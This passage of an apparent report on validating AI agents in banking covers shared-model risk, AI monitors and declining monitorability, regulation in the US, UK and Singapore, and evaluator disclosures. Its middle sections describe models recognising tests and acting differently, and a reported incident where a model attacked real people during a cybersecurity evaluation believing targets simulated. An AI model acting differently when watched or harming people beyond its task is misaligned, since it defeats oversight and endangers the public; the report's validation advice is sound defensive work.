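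Their other main concern is that many agents could share one foundation model. A single fault could then affect all of them at once, and adding more agents or banks would not spread the risk. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't establish how large this danger is. But the danger would be hard to reduce quickly if, as participants in the Bank of England's roundtables expected, switching AI vendors becomes more difficult once agents are part of a firm's main business processes.

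Requiring a person to approve every action limits the harm but removes much of the benefit. At two minutes each, 20,000 approvals would take about 670 hours a month, the work of at least four full-time employees. A common alternative is to have a second AI model read the agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes out, and block anything suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, studies how well such monitors can work. AISI explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that oversight matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

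### Models that recognize a test

A default model gives the same application the same probability of default whether a validator or a customer submits it. A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, because it can detect signs of a test, such as an obviously invented customer. If it does, the test doesn't show what the model will do in use, however large the sample.

This already happens with advanced models. The AI developer Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 were more aware of their situation than its other recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

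A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. Anthropic tried to measure whether it does, using tools that read some of the model's internal states. The company found signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a test result for the effect.

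Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK institute, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe that nothing was real.

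Banks could reasonably adopt this advice. If an agent sends money to the wrong account in a test, the validator should not dismiss the error on the grounds that the agent had detected that the account was fake. Validators should trust a good result less than a bad one, because a model that detects a test may act more carefully than usual.

A bank can also test for the difference directly. The lender could take 600 real messages that its assistant has already answered, resubmit them in the test system, and have people grade both sets of drafts without knowing which is which. Suppose 24 messages led to an error only in live use, six led to an error only in the test, and the rest had the same result both times. If the setting made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 700 such tests. Validators would first look for an ordinary cause, such as an outdated document in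 one of the systems. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend comparing outputs between the development and live systems for that reason.

The comparison requires some live use, so the bank should start with a small pilot in which employees check every output. For an assistant that drafts replies, the model's ability to recognize tests is probably a minor problem compared with ordinary mistakes. It matters more for agents with access to money or customer records.

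### What banks can borrow from outside evaluators

Organizations that evaluate AI developers depend on those developers for access, much as bank validators depend on vendors. In October 2026 the nonprofit METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review states at the outset that it relies only on Anthropic's internal report and is "relatively lightweight". It also discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part but redacted nothing, and that METR made minor changes after the company's comments without changing its conclusions.

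A bank could require the same kind of statement in every validation report. For a vendor model, the validators might record that they saw no training data, tested the model on 10,000 of the bank's own loans, and changed two paragraphs of the report at the vendor's request. The committee that approves the model would then know how much it could rely on the validation, though the validation itself would be no better. For a model built inside the bank, the validators could disclose whether the developers or the head of lending had asked for changes.

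Banks could also share an evaluator, since SR 26-2 accepts validation of vendor products by outside parties. A vendor that refuses to show its code and training data to 50 banks might show them to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. Each bank would then need to test only how the model performs on its own customers. But any error the evaluator missed would reach all 50 banks, and an evaluator paid by the vendor would have a reason to be lenient.

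### Rules for generative models and agents

The American agencies left generative models and agents out of SR 26-2, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and advised banks to let their general risk management practices determine the controls. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about AI themselves. In April 2026, the OCC (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask the public for information about model risk, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

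On November 4, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review such systems. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence", which OCC staff define as the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, so the term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework sets no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it.

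Under the framework, a system's risk may depend on what it can do and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how sophisticated it is. The OCC's example is that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This sensibly corrects SR 26-2, which generally does not count fixed rules as models, regardless of how much money they can move.

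The framework is less definite about validation. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", and banks may adapt how often they review a system and how independent the reviewers are. The law firm adds that the framework shows banks what examiners may ask about, so many banks will probably prepare for those questions even though they don't have to.

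The UK has no separate rules for generative models in banks, and most participants in the Bank of England's roundtables saw no need for detailed ones yet. But several said their current approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative models and agents spread. They thought it was no longer realistic to understand how the most complex models turn inputs into outputs, and several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Firms would benefit from a less demanding standard, so their view is not neutral, but the difficulties Bhattacharyya and colleagues had with explanation tools support it.

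Singapore has gone furthest. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. A bank therefore could not excuse a failure because its vendor had kept the training data secret.

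The requirements for oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the requirements for controls over the life of each system follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert. Banks can already use a banking industry handbook on safeguards for generative AI and a toolkit with case studies, both published in March 2026 and described in Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Guidance on agents is less settled. The authority proposed a framework of safeguards for them in July 2026, and *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the authority will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.
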